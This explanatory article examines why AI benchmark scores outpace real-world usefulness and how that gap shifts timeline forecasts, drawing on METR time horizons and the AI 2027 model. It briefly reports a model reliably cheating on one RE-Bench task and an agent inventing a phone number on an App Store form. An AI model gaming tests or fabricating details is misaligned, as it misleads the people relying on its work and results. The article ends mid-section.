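# How the gap between AI benchmark scores and real-world usefulness affects AI timeline and risk forecasts

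## From a benchmark score to a forecast

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions, and others require systems to fix bugs in real software. Developers and independent groups run the same benchmarks on each new system, and forecasters extend the trend in scores to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Governments, companies and safety researchers use these estimates, called timelines, to judge how long they have to prepare for AI that might transform the economy or cause serious harm.

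Benchmark scores have risen much faster than AI's usefulness, meaning its effect on real work in time saved, output accepted and money earned. As of late 2026, the strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yet in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, published in February 2026, about 90% of firms reported that AI had no effect on their employment or productivity over the previous three years (cited in Brookings, 2026).

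Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models grow more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect (those who think AI will transform the economy within a few years), but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". A forecaster who extends the trend in impressiveness will therefore predict an earlier date than one who extends the trend in usefulness. Choosing between the two trends requires some explanation of how test performance translates into real-world usefulness.

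### From the test to the economy

The chain from a benchmark score to an effect on the world has five links: the score, the ability to do real tasks, the products companies build on that ability, the adoption of those products, and the resulting economic or strategic effect. A strategic effect is a shift in power between states or companies, for instance when a company uses its AI to speed up its own research.

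Software gives an example of each. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source projects, and a system's score is the share it solves by changing the code so that automated tests pass. One test of its ability on real tasks is whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. A code editor with a built-in AI assistant is a product. Programmers adopt it when they reorganise their work around it, and the economic effect is more or cheaper software.

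Researchers measure the links in different ways. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan assigns benchmarks to AI methods and their capabilities, uplift studies to products, surveys to early adoption, and economic indicators to the stage at which organisations and laws adapt. His scheme has no separate measure for ability on real tasks. Evaluators have begun to measure this by asking experts to judge AI output, or by giving a system one long real-world task and closely studying what it does.

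An uplift study compares how fast or how well people work with and without AI help, or with different AI systems. Results vary a great deal with the setting. Brookings cites a field study in which an AI tool raised the number of issues that customer-support staff resolved per hour by 15% on average. It also cites a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, which are now long out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and asked everyone to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour result of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours of active work, a speed-up of 1.8x. This was a pilot with a single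 task, and it compared two AI systems with each other, so it does not refute the slowdown found in the earlier trial.

Survey estimates of AI use depend heavily on the question asked. In US Census data for February 2026, roughly 17.5% of American businesses had used AI in at least one function in the previous two weeks, while about 70% of firms in the executives' survey said they actively used it. How much people use AI also matters, and those executives averaged only about 1.5 hours a week. Economic statistics come last and are the noisiest. A January 2026 revision lowered the official count of American jobs for March 2025 by almost 900,000, enough to change earlier calculations of output per worker.

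### Benchmark overstatement

One explanation of the gap is that benchmark scores overstate what AI systems can do on real tasks. If so, the error enters the forecast early, in the step from score to ability, and affects every later step.

A forecast based on a benchmark score relies on the benchmark's construct validity, a term from psychological testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the thing under study. Narayanan gives the example of the bar exam. An AI system can pass it, but lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a pass is weak evidence that the system can advise a client. The exam works tolerably well for people because someone who can pass it has usually acquired other skills that lawyers need, but that inference does not hold for AI systems.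 The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) notes that a Google system earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a clock-reading test read 50.1% of analogue clocks correctly, against 90.1% for people.

Benchmark designers often don't examine whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for treating a convenient score as a valid measure of something complex without such evidence.

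METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured the gap for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

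Their objections ranged from untidy style to a failure to fix the original fault. The AI systems had one attempt each, whereas human developers revise their work after comments, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the objections. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that a 60% score shouldn't be read as "resolves 60% of real problems", but it tells us little about the limits of what the systems can do.

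*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Developers can train directly on any task precise enough to grade automatically, and test questions leak into training data. If training on checkable tasks drives much of the progress, ability should lag most on tasks that can't be graded automatically. Recent evidence fits this prediction. METR's November 2026 measurements, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

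Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds across repeated attempts and unusual cases. A car that starts nine mornings in ten would get through most test drives, but its owner would still need another way to get to work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and then averages over tasks. A system that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has a consistency of 1, while a system that solves each task on half of its attempts has a consistency of 0. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but a manager could give the consistent system the tasks it always solves and not have to check the results.

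Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid 2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Overall reliability improved only a little over that period, moderately on simulated customer service and barely at all on general assistant tasks. The evidence is narrow because they used only two benchmarks and one software set-up on each. Still, the result helps to explain how accuracy can rise while employers remain hesitant to use the models. The researchers observe that people may be glad of an assistant that gets nine tasks in ten right, but couldn't leave it to work alone if they had no way to predict which task it would fail.

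### When scores understate ability

Benchmarks can also understate what an agent can do. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise do because it hits a rate limit or a CAPTCHA, and evaluators who run hundreds of tasks can't give each one a large budget. Kapoor and colleagues therefore gave one agent, running on Opus 4.6, a single real job: build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times, but only once because of the agent's own mistake, when it lost track of some login credentials. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and the agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. One success also gives little idea of how often the agent would succeed.

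A single benchmark can both understate and overstate what models can do. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that about 30% were broken. Some of these had tests too strict to accept correct work, which lowers scores, while others had tests too thin to catch incomplete work, which raises them. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken ones.

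### Diffusion lag

The rival explanation, diffusion lag, is that the ability is real but people and organisations are slow to adopt it. A firm that wants more from AI than small time savings has to put its data in order, train staff, redesign jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Its measured productivity may fall during these changes and recover later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Narayanan relies heavily on such delays in forecasting that the effects of AI will unfold over decades, as those of factory electrification did.

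Patel calls the appeal to diffusion "cope". If models were like people on a server, he argues, firms would adopt them faster than they hire staff, since a model could read a company's whole message archive in minutes, and a firm that had vetted one copy could start another without the risk of hiring a stranger. He also cites the researcher Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so AI with human abilities would too. These arguments work well against the claim that present systems already equal a human employee. They are much weaker against the claim that a system that can do many parts of a job, but not all, will spread slowly. Such a system forces a firm to rearrange everyone else's tasks, which a new colleague does not.

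Both explanations can be true at once, even in one company. A software firm might at first ignore coding tools that would help it (diffusion lag), then adopt them and find that it must rewrite half the code they produce (benchmark overstatement).

### What the gap does to a date

Many forecasts extend one particular score, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. METR sets out its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

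p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance that the system succeeds, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If b were 1, the system would succeed on 80% of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and on 20% of tasks four times as long.

An AI with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the AI may finish them in minutes. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that its human times are for people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon represents much less than a professional's full day of work. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase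 from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Suppose the trend in time horizons points to 2028 for a system that can carry out a month-long software project, and a forecaster then learns how little AI has done for software firms so far. If the reason is benchmark overstatement, real ability trails the score, and the forecaster should expect such a system later than 2028. If the reason is diffusion lag, the 2028 forecast stands, but firms will feel the effect later. In the meantime there is a growing deployment overhang, meaning useful capability that exists but is not yet in use.

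| Forecast | Under benchmark overstatement | Under diffusion lag |
|---|---|---|
| Date of a capability | Later than the score trend implies | Unchanged |
| Date of an economic effect | Later, because the ability itself comes later | Later, because adoption takes time after the ability exists |
| Abruptness | Lower: effects grow roughly as fast as real ability | Possibly high: firms could take up a stock of unused ability all at once |
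| Risk | Dangerous abilities come later, but firms may trust systems that fail in ways the scores hid | Dangerous abilities come on time, and a few users could misuse them before the wider economy changes |

Some of the best evidence for telling the explanations apart comes from people who already have the tools. The developers in METR's 2025 trial had AI tools and still worked more slowly, so slow adoption cannot account for that result, although inexperience with the tools might explain part of it. The support staff, by contrast, gained 15%, so for work like theirs, much of the missing effect may be due to employers not having adopted such a tool yet.

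## How far an inflated score moves a forecast date

When a score overstates real ability, correcting for the overstatement moves the forecast date later. A constant overstatement delays the date by a fixed number of months, while a growing one causes a longer delay for more distant targets. Time horizons suit this calculation because they have grown regularly enough to extend with simple arithmetic, and because several researchers have compared them with performance on messier work.

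### The trend that forecasters extend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method with 170 tasks. The easiest took a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer tasks took about eight hours and required a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies. METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, and ran each AI model about eight times on every task.

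The researchers then plotted each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fitted a straight line, which implies that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence range of 166 to 240. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3, from early 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

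Kwa and colleagues trusted the slope of the trend line more than any one model's horizon. A task set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together, which moves the line up without changing its slope.

When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8. But even the larger set, with 228 tasks, soon had too few tasks that the newest models failed. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it included 19 software tasks METR expected to take a person more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The model's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

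With so few failures, small choices in the analysis start to matter. In a research note, METR (2026) describes a modelling mistake. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The human times are uncertain too. Fithian notes that for 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this kind of uncertainty included. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

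The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that take people much longer, so METR can again measure the newest models, at least on work that a program can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a working month around the middle of 2027, a year before the earliest date in the 2025 projection.

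METR nevertheless warns in the update's title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of METR's judgment tasks. A single horizon in hours describes progress on coding much better than progress on work like that.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Suppose that a horizon stands at H0 today and doubles every d months. The wait until it reaches a target H* is the number of doublings still needed, multiplied by the length of each:

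T = d · log2(H*/H0)

The logarithm to base 2 counts the doublings, so a target eight times higher is three doublings away. Now suppose that the benchmark overstates the real horizon by a constant factor k. Real ability then starts from H0/k, and the wait becomes

T = d · log2(k · H*/H0) = d · log2(H*/H0) + d · log2(k)

The extra term, d · log2(k), doesn't depend on the target. Correcting a fourfold overstatement moves the forecast date later by two doubling times, whether the target is month-long projects or decade-long ones.

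If the horizon on real work doubles more slowly than the benchmark horizon, every D months instead of every d months, then D replaces d throughout the formula and the entire wait is multiplied by D/d.

This example uses an H0 of 16 hours, the limit of what METR's older task set could measure, and a d of four months. The table shows the wait in months for targets of 160 hours, about one month of work, and 2,000 hours, about a year.

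| Assumption | Wait for 160 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark horizon is accurate | 13 | 28 |
| Benchmark overstates the horizon fourfold | 21 | 36 |
| Real doubling time is 8 months | 27 | 56 |
| Both errors | 43 | 72 |

The fourfold overstatement adds eight months in either column. The slower doubling time adds 13 months to the nearer target and 28 to the farther one. With both errors, the overstatement adds 16 months instead of eight, because each of the two doublings needed to make it up takes twice as long.

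If the real horizon grows more slowly than the benchmark horizon, the gap between them widens. In the third row, the two are equal at the start, but the benchmark horizon doubles twice for every doubling of the real one. After 27 months, the real horizon reaches 160 hours and the benchmark horizon reaches 1,600, overstating the real one tenfold.

A widening gap therefore matters more than a fixed one for most forecasts, especially for distant targets. The exception is when the fixed gap is large and the target is near. A constant tenfold overstatement would delay the 160-hour milestone by 13 months, as much as the slower doubling time does.

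The measurement errors described above are mostly of the fixed kind. If every horizon were too high by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the forecast date would move by about five months at a four-month doubling time. That is worth correcting, but only a persistent difference in growth rates or a very large fixed gap could turn a forecast of 2028 into one of 2035. The AI 2027 forecast adds a separate allowance for the gap between benchmarks and real work.

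### How large a fixed gap might be

One source of overstatement is whose time METR measures. Kwa and colleagues gave AI agents a small set of coding jobs from METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these jobs as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. Treating a horizon as hours of an experienced maintainer's work could therefore overstate it by a factor of 5 to 18. If horizons double every four months, this moves a forecast date by 9 to 17 months.

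Automatic scoring is another source of inflation. METR reports that agents' performance "drops substantially" when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. In METR's SWE-bench study, for instance, maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

Halving the success rate doesn't halve the time horizon, however. Suppose that reviewers accept a share a of the work that passes automatic tests, whatever the length of the task. An agent then produces acceptable work half the time only on tasks where it passes the tests with probability 1/(2a). Putting that probability into METR's success curve, where b is the steepness, gives the overstatement:

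k = (1 / (2a − 1))^(1/b)

When b is 1, the horizon shrinks by a factor of 1.25 at a 90% acceptance rate, 2.5 at 70%, and 5 at 60%. The formula stops working at 50%, because even an agent that passed every test would have only half its work accepted, so no task length would give it a 50% horizon.

Real reviewers probably accept short, simple fixes more often than long ones, so the true horizon for acceptable work is unlikely to vanish. But the calculation shows how a benchmark can look moderately inflated as a percentage and hugely inflated as a horizon, so a forecaster can't simply set k to 2 based on the maintainers' rejection rate.

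### Asking for more than half

A 50% success rate is too low for much paid work, so some forecasters prefer the horizon at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days compared with 207 for 50% horizons. The formula therefore treats the stricter standard as a fixed gap. At a four-month doubling time, a fivefold shorter horizon moves the forecast date back by about nine months.

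A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability had a horizon of about 15 minutes at 80%. Shortly after METR's 2025 paper appeared, the research group Epoch AI extended the same curve to 99% and got a horizon of less than a minute. If that were right, a model that could complete an hour-long programming task half the time would be of little use for work that needs 99% reliability.

Estimates of the 99% horizon depend heavily on the shape of METR's curve in a region with almost no data. On that curve, the 50% horizon is longer than the horizon at success rate p by a factor of (p/(1 − p))^(1/b), where b sets the curve's steepness. The fraction p/(1 − p) is 4 at 80% and 99 at 99%. If the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% horizon, b is 1 and the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter. If the 80% horizon is six times shorter, b is about 0.77 and the 99% horizon is about 380 times shorter.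 Both 80% ratios are within the range METR observed. At a four-month doubling time, requiring 99% rather than 50% success delays the forecast date by 26 to 34 months, assuming the curve has the right shape.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because an accurate figure would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. One faulty task in a hundred would account for all the failures a 99% standard allows. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at about the same rate as those at 50% and 80%, but has not measured this. If that is right, requiring higher reliability makes the forecast date later but doesn't change how fast horizons grow.

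People don't reach 99% on these tasks either. Epoch AI points out that the professionals METR timed succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Some lacked the right expertise, and the pay encouraged people to give up early, so this result is weak evidence of how reliable a motivated expert would be. Still, it is a reason not to treat 99% as the human standard that AI has yet to meet.

The average also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

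### Whether the gap is widening

The evidence on whether the gap is growing is mixed, and the most reassuring part is old. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messy tasks than on clean ones of the same length but improved at a similar pace on both, as they would if the gap were fixed. However, those models date from 2025 or earlier, and even the messy tasks were scored automatically.

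Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering) estimated that, as of March 2026, AI time horizons were two to three times shorter on randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's task set, and that the gap was not growing rapidly. If horizons double every four months, a gap of that size delays a forecast date by only four to six months.

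*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal use of AI. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would imply. If the gap stayed fixed at a factor of 33 to 41, it would delay a forecast date by about 20 months, assuming time horizons double every four months. If the gap keeps widening, the delay would keep growing too.

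Naam's factor and Redwood's can't be measurements of the same quantity at different times. If the gap had grown from threefold in March to 33-fold in October, it would have doubled about every two months. The benchmark horizon doubled only about every three and a half months, so the real horizon would have had to shrink, but OpenAI's internal horizon grew. Redwood's estimate is also for 50% success, while Naam's is for 80%, where the result depends more on the slope of the curve.

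Naam's comparison also has weaknesses. His benchmark figures are METR-style horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. His internal figures depend on which tasks staff choose to give the models. If staff assign harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability. Four months is also a short time to establish a trend. But his data come from actual work, unlike METR's task set, and a gap that large would be hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

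The best reason to expect a widening gap is that some abilities improve more slowly than others. Redwood Research reports that models have poor judgment in many domains, and that their judgment is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents. One possible explanation is that judgment comes mainly from pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, while much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The author guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

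In the example above, that guess would give a doubling time of 8 to 12 months for work that depends on judgment. Models would then take 27 to 40 months to reach a 160-hour horizon on such work, compared with 13 months on the benchmark. The guess is speculation about a cause, but it is consistent with METR's November update, in which models did well on coding and poorly on designing evaluations.

Forecasters currently have good reason to treat the gap as roughly fixed for well-specified programming and probably widening for work that depends on judgment, so using the same correction for both would be wrong for one of them.

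### Work on which AI does better than its horizon

For some software tasks, benchmarks understate what AI can do. Redwood Research estimated that the 50% horizon on programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and that need no new ideas, was about 20 times longer than on METR's task set. The author had expected a factor of about four, and thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. The estimate put the horizon between a month and several years.

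The estimate rests partly on the author's own trials. After spending an hour or two on instructions, he had AI agents attempt two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each. The code was low quality, and he sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going. On a hard AI research task that required good ideas about something already well optimised, similar agents made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress.

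Agents do well on easily checked work because they can write their own tests, try a solution, see what fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. Being easy to check makes these tasks easy to train on too. METR also scores its tasks automatically, but the agent often can't run that scoring while it works.

If a benchmark understates ability, k is below 1 and the formula's correction is negative. With k equal to 1/20, the date moves about 17 months earlier. The wait for 160 hours in the example was 13 months, so AI has already reached that milestone on this kind of work. Someone forecasting when AI can rewrite a large program to a clear specification should therefore expect an earlier date than METR's trend implies, and someone forecasting when AI can run a research programme should expect a later one.

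The Redwood author raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He did so even though he thinks relatively little of the work at AI companies is this easy to check. One reason is that an agent that can notice and fix its own mistakes may be able to keep working indefinitely, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon would be easier than the one before.

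Such acceleration matters much more for distant targets than for near ones. If each doubling took 10% less time than the previous one, starting from four months, a tenfold increase would take about 12 months instead of 13, and a thousandfold increase would take about 26 months instead of 40. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than an accelerating curve did, but those models could rarely finish a task of several hours, let alone one that took months.

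Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, made a similar revision within weeks. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, she forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon on METR-style tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

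The November figure of about a working week is near the top of her January range and well below her March guess. This is only a rough test, because the year isn't over and METR has changed its task set. But it suggests that her original forecast was too low, and that she may have raised it too much after one noisy measurement.

Cotra also questioned whether ever longer horizons are the right target. An hour of work on one bug is hard to divide among several people, but a year-long software project usually consists of smaller pieces. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might act as managers and divide a much larger project among the others. The forecaster's target would then fall from 2,000 hours to 80, and the wait in the example from 28 months to about nine.

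She doubts this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself be a two-month task. If the target were two months' work, or about 330 hours, the wait would be around 17 months.

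## How AI 2027 modelled the gap between benchmarks and real work

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which a leading AI company hands its coding over to AI early in 2027 and has AI far more capable than any person by the end of that year. To support this timeline, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) modelled the gap between benchmarks and real work in *Timelines Forecast*. They took a hard benchmark, listed the abilities an AI system that had mastered it would still lack, and estimated how many months of progress each would take.

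AI 2027's milestone was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. It is cheap enough that 5% of the company's computing budget would pay for 30 such agents per human research engineer. The milestone is reached inside one company, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy hardly affects its date. The gaps AI 2027 models between benchmarks and real work therefore come almost entirely from benchmarks overstating AI's abilities.

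### From a saturated benchmark to a superhuman coder

The benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks from METR, such as fine-tuning a small language model to answer questions. A program scores the result, and the AI can check its score as it works. The median score was 0.12 for people who spent two hours on a task and 0.66 for those who spent eight. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, dropping one that models could pass by luck and another on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated.

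AI 2027 defined saturation as an average score of 1.5, which would beat about 95% of human attempts and which the forecasters thought was roughly the best person's average. The top AI score at the time was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assumed that it would level off at around 2.0, and got a saturation date in 2026. However, the simulation used dates based on their own judgment. Lifland and FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed its own estimates, both gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031. Jurkovic's ran from August 2025 to November 2026.

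An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do an eight-hour job that changes about 250 lines of code, with a score to guide it. Engineers at AI companies work on far larger programs, often from a vague request and with no score. Lifland and Jurkovic divided this difference into seven gaps that an AI has to cross in order. The table gives the median estimate for each gap, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

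| Gap | What the AI must newly be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Make large changes across 500,000 lines of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects whose code interacts | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
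| Specialisation | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Whatever the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon row is calculated by counting doublings, as with METR's trend. Lifland guessed that an AI saturating RE-Bench would have a time horizon of about 2.5 hours at 80% reliability, that the milestone required a horizon of roughly 90 hours, and that the horizon would by then double every three months. Going from 2.5 to 90 hours takes about five doublings, or 15 months. The simulation, which varies all three guesses at once, gave 18 months.

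The medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months, but the median total is longer because each estimate has a long tail of slow outcomes. Lifland's 80% interval for cost and speed, for example, runs from 1 to 48 months, which implies an average of about 22 months even though the median is 6.9. When several estimates like this are added, one long delay is enough to make the total long. The median total would equal the sum of the medians only if the gaps always ran long or short together. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7 between the gaps, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it.

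The total also has to shrink, because AI would speed up AI research along the way. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI help speeds up only the first half. If v is the speed of algorithmic progress relative to 2024, overall progress runs at (1 + v)/2. They let v grow with f, the share of the total gap already crossed:

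v = v0^(1 − f) · v1^f

Here v0 is the speed at RE-Bench saturation and v1 is the speed once superhuman coders exist. Lifland's median guesses were about 1.17 and 8.5. As the speed rises from v0 to v1, 43 months of progress at the 2024 pace take about 22 calendar months. If RE-Bench saturated around the end of 2026, near the middle of Lifland's range, the superhuman coder would arrive in late 2028. The full simulation gave a median of December 2028.

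| Median date for a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 | 2027 | 2032 |
| Time-horizon method, April 2025 | 2027 | 2027 | – |
| Personal forecast, April 2025 | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |
| Benchmarks and gaps, May 2025 revision | 2030 | – | – |
| Time-horizon method, May 2025 revision | 2029 | – | – |

The personal forecasts also allow for things outside the models, such as geopolitics. Lifland made the May revision alone, and it moved his benchmarks-and-gaps median 15 months later, to March 2030. About eight of those months came from better accounting for diminishing returns in software research, where each further advance needs more effort than the last.

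All these distributions are extremely wide. Lifland's 80% interval after the revision ran from February 2026 to 2095.

### The gaps that nobody had measured

FutureSearch gave the shortest estimate of the three for the time-horizon gap, where all three had the same data from METR's trend, and the longest for every other gap. Without the time-horizon row, the estimates add up to about 25 months for Lifland, 17 for Jurkovic and 62 for FutureSearch.

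Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch called feedback loops the biggest disagreement. Companies train AI on tasks where a person or an automatic test can check whether the result is good. He argued that if a software project takes a person six months, collecting examples of such projects or checking an AI's attempts could easily take the researchers six months too. He also doubted that continuing the old trend would be enough to take a system from making small changes to making 20,000-line changes to a huge program. His main candidate for a gap missing from the list was teamwork, since a group of agents has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to combine the results.

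Jurkovic's median estimate of three months for feedback loops looks low even against his own evidence. He reasoned that the whole gap would take 12 to 24 months to cross and that an AI able to do very long projects would already have crossed about half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. But he thought the skill might carry over from easily checked tasks, so he lowered the bottom of his interval to half a month. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the ends of the interval, so with an upper end of 18 months, the median fell to three.

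Later evidence supports FutureSearch's worry about feedback. In Redwood Research's trials, agents got much further on easily checked software projects than on a research task that needed good ideas, so they had made good progress on the first gaps on the list but still struggled with the third. This makes three months look too short for the third gap, though it doesn't settle whether 18 months is right.

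### The same allowance in a single number

The companion method in *Timelines Forecast* starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, doubles it every 4.5 months, and stops when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. It has no list of gaps, so the choice of stopping point has to account for everything that METR's tasks leave out.

Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a six-month time horizon on real work. He set the requirement on METR's tasks at ten years, because those tasks come with clear feedback and because METR timed people who were new to the code. Ten years is 20 times six months, and a 20-fold increase takes about 19 months at 4.5 months per doubling. In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, his five gaps other than time horizon and cost add up to about 18 months. He therefore allowed nearly the same time in both models, although he preferred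 benchmarks-and-gaps because it lists the gaps separately.

Jurkovic's stopping point was only 1.5 months on METR's tasks. He thought an AI at that level could automate large parts of AI research with a little help from people.

### Criticism of the curves

The pseudonymous critic titotal examined the simulation code in June 2025 and argued that neither method deserved much trust. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* concedes a few mistakes but rejects most of the criticisms.

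The most serious one concerned the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland and Jurkovic gave 40 to 45% probability to a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The waiting times then form a series with a finite sum:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

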